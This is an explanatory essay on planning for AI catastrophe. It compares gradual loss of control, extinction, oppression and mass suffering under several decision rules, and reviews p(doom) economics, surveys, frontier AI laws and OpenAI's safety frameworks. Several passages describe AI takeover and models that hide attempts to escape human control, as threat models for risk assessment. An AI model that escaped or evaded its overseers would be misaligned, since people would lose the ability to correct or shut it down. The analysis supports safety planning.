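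Suppose a severe shock, such as a war or a pandemic, has a 2% chance of striking each year, and society fails to recover from one shock in a thousand. The chance of an unrecoverable collapse within a century is then about 0.2%. If accumulated damage raises the failure rate to one in ten, the chance rises to about 18%, even though shocks are no more frequent. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to estimate the critical threshold. Without some estimate, it is hard to tell a society that is losing its resilience from one with ordinary problems. A collapse also has to be permanent to count as existential.

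The route Kulveit and colleagues describe leads to a world that may function well but no longer serves people, which could mean anything from a comfortable loss of control to extinction. Kasirzadeh's route leads to collapse. By most of the moral views compared earlier, neither outcome is as bad as astronomical suffering. Limiting optimisation changes how likely each outcome is, but not this ranking. A limit such as the quantiliser's keeps rare outcomes rare, but does nothing about outcomes that are already fairly likely without a strong optimiser.

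An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose flourishing is worth 1, a comfortable loss of control is worth 0.1, and society has a 5% chance of drifting into that loss of control. The expected loss, compared with flourishing, is 0.045. If a quantiliser keeps the chance of mass suffering to one in ten thousand, and mass suffering is worth −1, the expected loss from it is only 0.0002. Mass suffering would have to be about 450 times as bad as flourishing is good before it outweighed the gradual loss of control. With an unlimited value minimiser, mass suffering would be almost certain and would outweigh the loss of control at any of these values.

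That conclusion assumes that mass suffering is rare unless something aims for it, which may be wrong. Factory farming, the usual comparison for incidental s-risks, came about through competition between many producers. If minds that suffer were useful in an economy run by AI systems, competition could lead to their creation in the same way, without a single strong optimiser. If the starting chance of mass suffering were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1% would guarantee only that the chance was at most 10%.

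## Choosing which worst case to plan for

A planner who has to choose between preventing a fairly likely loss of control and preventing an unlikely future of mass suffering needs to estimate the severity and probability of each, and needs a rule for combining them. People who agree on these estimates may still plan for different outcomes because they use different rules.

### Badness, probability and expected loss

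In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein recommends judging the probability of a risk separately from its severity. For example, he thinks a superintelligent system with a misaligned goal is unlikely to cause disaster, but the harm could be very great if it did. He accepts that people with different values will disagree about severity, and expects better results if different groups work on different risks.

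The table below applies this to four outcomes, using invented probabilities and values. Extinction is worth 0 and flourishing 1, and the future flourishes in the remaining 83.9% of cases. An outcome's loss is 1 minus its value, and its expected loss is that loss multiplied by its probability.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
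| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Lasting oppression | 1% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Mass suffering | 0.1% | −10 | 11 | 0.011 |

Mass suffering is the worst of the four outcomes and gradual loss of control the least bad. Ranking them by probability reverses this order. Ranking them by expected loss does too, because the probabilities differ by a factor of 100 and the losses by a factor of only about 12.

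That order depends on the moral view behind the values. If mass suffering is valued below −14, its expected loss is greater than that of oppression. Below −49, it also exceeds that of extinction, and below −89, that of loss of control. Extinction ranks above loss of control for anyone who considers a comfortable life without control more than half as good as flourishing.

The outcomes may also affect one another. Sohl-Dickstein recommends considering "cascading consequences", because an early disruption could damage the institutions people need to deal with later risks. If one in fifty futures with a gradual loss of control ended in mass suffering, that route alone would give mass suffering a probability of 0.2%, twice the figure in the table.

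### Four decision rules

Planners choose between actions, and each action leaves several outcomes possible. Suppose a planner can afford only one of four programmes, each aimed at a different outcome in the table. Three of them would completely prevent their outcome and lead to flourishing instead. The programme against mass suffering would only make it slightly less bad, raising its value from −10 to −9. The planner could use any of these rules:

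- Expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the programme with the highest total.
- Maximin: choose the programme whose worst possible result is least bad, however unlikely that result is.
- Minimax regret: for each situation that might arise, work out how much worse a programme does than the best programme for that situation. This difference is the regret. Choose the programme whose largest regret is smallest.
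- Average of the worst 1%: sort all cases from worst to best, and choose the programme with the highest average value over the worst hundredth of them. Banks use a similar measure, called expected shortfall, for financial risk.

The table shows how each programme scores, with the winner under each rule in bold.

| Programme against | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret | Average of the worst 1% |
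|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of control | **0.924** | −10 | 1.5 | −1.45 |
| Extinction | 0.884 | −10 | 1.5 | −1.45 |
| Lasting oppression | 0.849 | −10 | **1** | **−1** |
| Mass suffering | 0.835 | **−9** | 1.5 | −1.35 |

Expected value favours the programme against loss of control because that outcome is the most likely. Maximin favours the programme against mass suffering, and would even if the chance of mass suffering were one in a trillion.

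Minimax regret favours the programme against oppression. If oppression were coming, choosing the wrong programme would lose 1.5 points that another could have saved, compared with only 1 point if mass suffering were coming, because no programme could do much about mass suffering. The average of the worst 1% also favours the programme against oppression, because nine-tenths of those cases are oppression and the rest are mass suffering.

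In this example, no rule ranks the programme against extinction first, though expected value would if a comfortable loss of control were worth more than 0.5. If the programme against mass suffering could prevent it completely, every rule except expected value would rank that programme first. A planner who averaged the worst 10% of cases instead of the worst 1% would choose the programme against loss of control.

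### Reasons to assume an adversary

A planner who uses maximin in effect assumes that an adversary will see their choice and then pick the worst outcome that choice allows. A value-minimising system would be such an adversary, but people may plan for one even if they don't expect anyone to build it.

One reason to assume that a system will do as much harm as it can is that this assumption can support a guarantee. If a defence holds against the most harmful thing a system could do with certain abilities, it also holds against any system with the same or lesser abilities, whatever its objective, so the planner doesn't have to estimate how likely each objective is.

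The assumption also helps with failures that nobody has thought of. A planner who prepares for ten known ways a system might go wrong has no protection against an eleventh. But a system without access to a laboratory can't use it to make a pathogen, whether through malice, a misunderstood instruction or a programming error.

Experience in computer security supports the same conclusion. If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, both will miss a randomly chosen attack one time in 10,000. But an attacker who can try 10,000 different attacks has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past both, and an attacker who knows how the safeguards work may need far fewer attempts.

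OpenAI has adopted some of this caution. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new AI laws, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the abilities a model shows in a single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later get more out of it. Such caution can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

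### Reasons not to

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcome, even if that outcome is also the least likely. In the example, the planner who follows it makes a one-in-a-thousand disaster slightly less bad and does nothing about a loss of control that is a hundred times as likely. The expected value of this choice is 0.089 lower than that of the programme against loss of control, a difference equal to more than half of the total expected loss in the first table.

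Maximin can also forbid nearly everything. Suppose an AI-designed medicine would save a million lives but had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of leading to human extinction. If withholding it carried no such risk, maximin would forbid its use. In practice, withholding it could also lead to extinction, since the medicine might have saved somebody who would later have prevented a war. If every available action could end in the same worst outcome, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

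Using expected value doesn't completely avoid the problem, because an extremely unlikely outcome can still dominate if it is bad enough. If mass suffering had a value of −1 trillion and a one-in-a-billion chance, its expected loss would be 1,000, about 6,000 times the combined expected loss of all four outcomes in the first table. If its chance were one in a trillion, its expected loss would be 1. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the decision would depend on little more than a guess.

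This difficulty is smaller if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. If no outcome were worth less than −1,000, a one-in-a-billion chance could add only about a millionth of a unit to the expected loss. But someone who thinks suffering has no such limit can't use this solution, and choosing the limit is itself a moral judgement.

### Limiting the adversary

A planner can keep some of the benefits of assuming an adversary without preparing for every possible one. Cryptographers, for instance, often assume that an attacker can perform only a limited number of calculations. An AI developer could likewise specify which tools a system can use, how many attempts it gets and what it knows about the safeguards. The British government's reasonable worst-case scenarios instead exclude highly unlikely extremes.

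Another approach limits how much the adversary can change the probabilities. Suppose it can make any outcome in the first table at most 100 times as likely. It would do the most harm by raising the chance of mass suffering from 0.1% to 10% and making oppression 90% likely. The expected value would then be

0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45

This is also the average of the worst 1% of cases when no programme changes the outcomes. Averaging the worst fraction q of cases always gives the same result as facing an adversary that can multiply any probability by at most 1/q, the same limit that applies to a quantiliser. If that limit is 1, the adversary can't change the probabilities, so the rule is the same as expected value. As the limit grows towards infinity, the rule becomes maximin over every outcome with a nonzero probability.

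A planner can therefore choose a rule between these two, but has to justify it. If the estimated chance of mass suffering is one in a million and the true chance is one in a hundred, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 10,000, and an adversary limited to a factor of 100 is too weak to cover the error. Limits on the adversary's tools and knowledge can also be wrong, because a system may find a use for a tool that its designers didn't foresee. Restricting the adversary makes action possible, but gives up some protection against unknown failures, which was one reason for assuming an adversary.

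### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

Economists have tried to calculate what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. "P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad.

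They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity. If AI never takes over, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and shares human goals, growth accelerates, perhaps to 30% a year. If it takes over with the wrong goals, everyone dies immediately. The planner's measure of welfare at any moment is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

Here C is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence minimum, and θ is the planner's risk aversion. At θ = 1 the formula becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare can never exceed 1/(θ − 1).

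The planner adds up welfare over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. If this total is W₀ without an AI takeover and W_A with a successful one, the planner is indifferent when the chance of extinction is

p = 1 − W₀/W_A

With a discount rate of 3% a year and growth of 30% after a successful takeover, the accepted risk falls sharply as risk aversion rises.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest accepted chance of immediate extinction |
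|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

At θ = 0.7, welfare after a successful takeover grows faster than the planner discounts it, so its total is infinite and outweighs any risk. At θ = 1.5, welfare can't exceed 2, and people are already so close to this limit that even enormous wealth adds little.

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. But they warn that people's attitudes to changes in consumption may not reveal how humanity should treat the risk of extinction. They also point out that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision for everyone, and may be unusually willing to gamble.

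The result also depends on how far above subsistence people live today. The published figures imply that the model sets present consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum. If it were only 50 times the minimum, the same formulas would put the accepted risk at about 8.8% for θ = 1.5 and 1.1% for θ = 2. People would then have much more to gain from growth, so the planner would accept more risk.

Greater patience can raise or lower the accepted risk, depending on θ. At θ = 1, lowering the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the accepted risk from 34% to 88%, because the benefits of faster growth keep adding up. At θ = 1.5, the same change lowers the accepted risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, because a very patient planner gives most weight to the distant future, when ordinary growth would have brought people almost to the limit of welfare.

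The timing of extinction also matters. If an AI takeover were certain to eventually end in extinction, the planner with θ = 1.5 would accept it only if people had at least 196 years of rapid growth first. This calculation uses the same 3% discount rate, which gives welfare two centuries from now less than 1% of the weight of welfare today.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. At θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% annual growth, consumption would still return to its starting level in about seven years. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that an initially aligned AI causes extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

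The model can't represent a future worse than extinction. It sets welfare after extinction at zero and assumes that consumption never falls below subsistence, so no living person has negative welfare. Suppose instead that one in ten failures led to mass suffering and the rest to extinction. If mass suffering were ten times as bad as success would be good, the accepted risk at θ = 1 would fall from 45% to 23%. If it were a hundred times as bad, the accepted risk would be about 4%. Including the worst outcome could therefore matter as much as the choice of risk-aversion level.

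### What estimates of doom include

Growiec and Prettner use "doom" for both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and list published estimates of its probability that range from 0% to almost 100%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives the lowest estimate, and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy give the highest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano put it at about 50%. The heads of several leading AI companies have said about 10–25%.

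These numbers may not measure the same thing. Christiano's 50% presumably includes other ways of ruining the future, since he put the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at only 11%. Someone who read the 50% as the probability of extinction could plan for the wrong problem.

In March 2026, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave, on average, a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100. AI accounted for about 3 of those percentage points. Growiec and Prettner note that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival won't be around to lose points for it.

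They break p(doom) down into four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and, if not, that people can't correct it when its goals go wrong later (p₄). The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

p(doom) is 19% if each probability is one half, and 20% if AI is certain to arrive and the other probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. But the chance of a takeover that stays beneficial is about 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second, so p(doom) alone gives little idea of what people might gain by taking the risk. Growiec and Prettner chose these inputs as illustrations and know of no survey in which experts have estimated them.

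Surveys by the research group AI Impacts also combine outcomes. In one question, AI researchers divide 100% between five long-run results of advanced AI, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In another, respondents give a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% for both of these outcomes.

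Neither answer shows how much of that 5% is extinction. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone and one who expects people to survive under permanent subjection could both answer 5%. The first question also has no separate category for a future worse than extinction, so a researcher who feared astronomical suffering would have to group it with a quick death for everyone. Combining the outcomes makes the questions easier to answer and is reasonable for finding out how many researchers are seriously worried, but it doesn't help someone choose between the four programmes.

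### Thresholds in law

Frontier AI laws define catastrophe by counting casualties and damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text of California's law, which covers risks that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

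- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

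Under these definitions, an incident that killed 51 people, one that killed all eight billion, and one that destroyed $2 billion of property but hurt nobody would all belong to the same category. This makes sense for laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, because a low threshold also covers smaller accidents that might warn of larger ones. A company that has to plan for 50 deaths can't leave extinction out, but the definitions give it no reason to treat extinction as more urgent.

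A gradual loss of control could fall outside the laws, since it might involve no single incident, no deaths and no crime. Lasting oppression might also go uncounted if the rulers kept people alive and uninjured. Both laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government, so a government that first changed the law could use AI to entrench itself without creating a "catastrophic risk" as the laws define it. Because the laws count injuries to people, they would probably not cover the suffering of digital minds.

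### Severity levels at OpenAI

OpenAI has used several thresholds, some much higher than those in the laws. The table compares them.

| Document | Term | People harmed | Economic or property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
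| *Preparedness Framework*, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a high bar so that the most severe risks receive enough attention, although the company's safeguards also cover lesser harms. The original version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, explicitly included existential risk but put it in the same category as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so the thresholds may change.

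The levels in OpenAI's frameworks measure what a model can do, not how much damage a disaster would cause. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company believed that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Someone could use this same level of capability to steal money, shut down hospitals or help a small group seize a government, with very different outcomes.

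The *Frontier Governance Framework* recognises some harms besides death and damage. One of its categories is "harmful manipulation", which includes interfering in elections and undermining democracy, though OpenAI describes its work on this as exploratory. Another is loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its highest tier is for a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide attempts to escape human control. A model would be in that tier whether it went on to run the world kindly, kill everyone or create vast numbers of suffering minds.

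The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, covers a wider range of harms than the laws do. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control is listed as a malfunction and threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, which separates a sudden escape by an AI system from a slow decline in people's ability to decide for themselves. But the categories are based on how harm comes about, so the same outcome could appear in more than one. Lasting oppression, for instance, could result from a dictator's misuse of AI, a malfunctioning system that takes control, or years of growing dependence.
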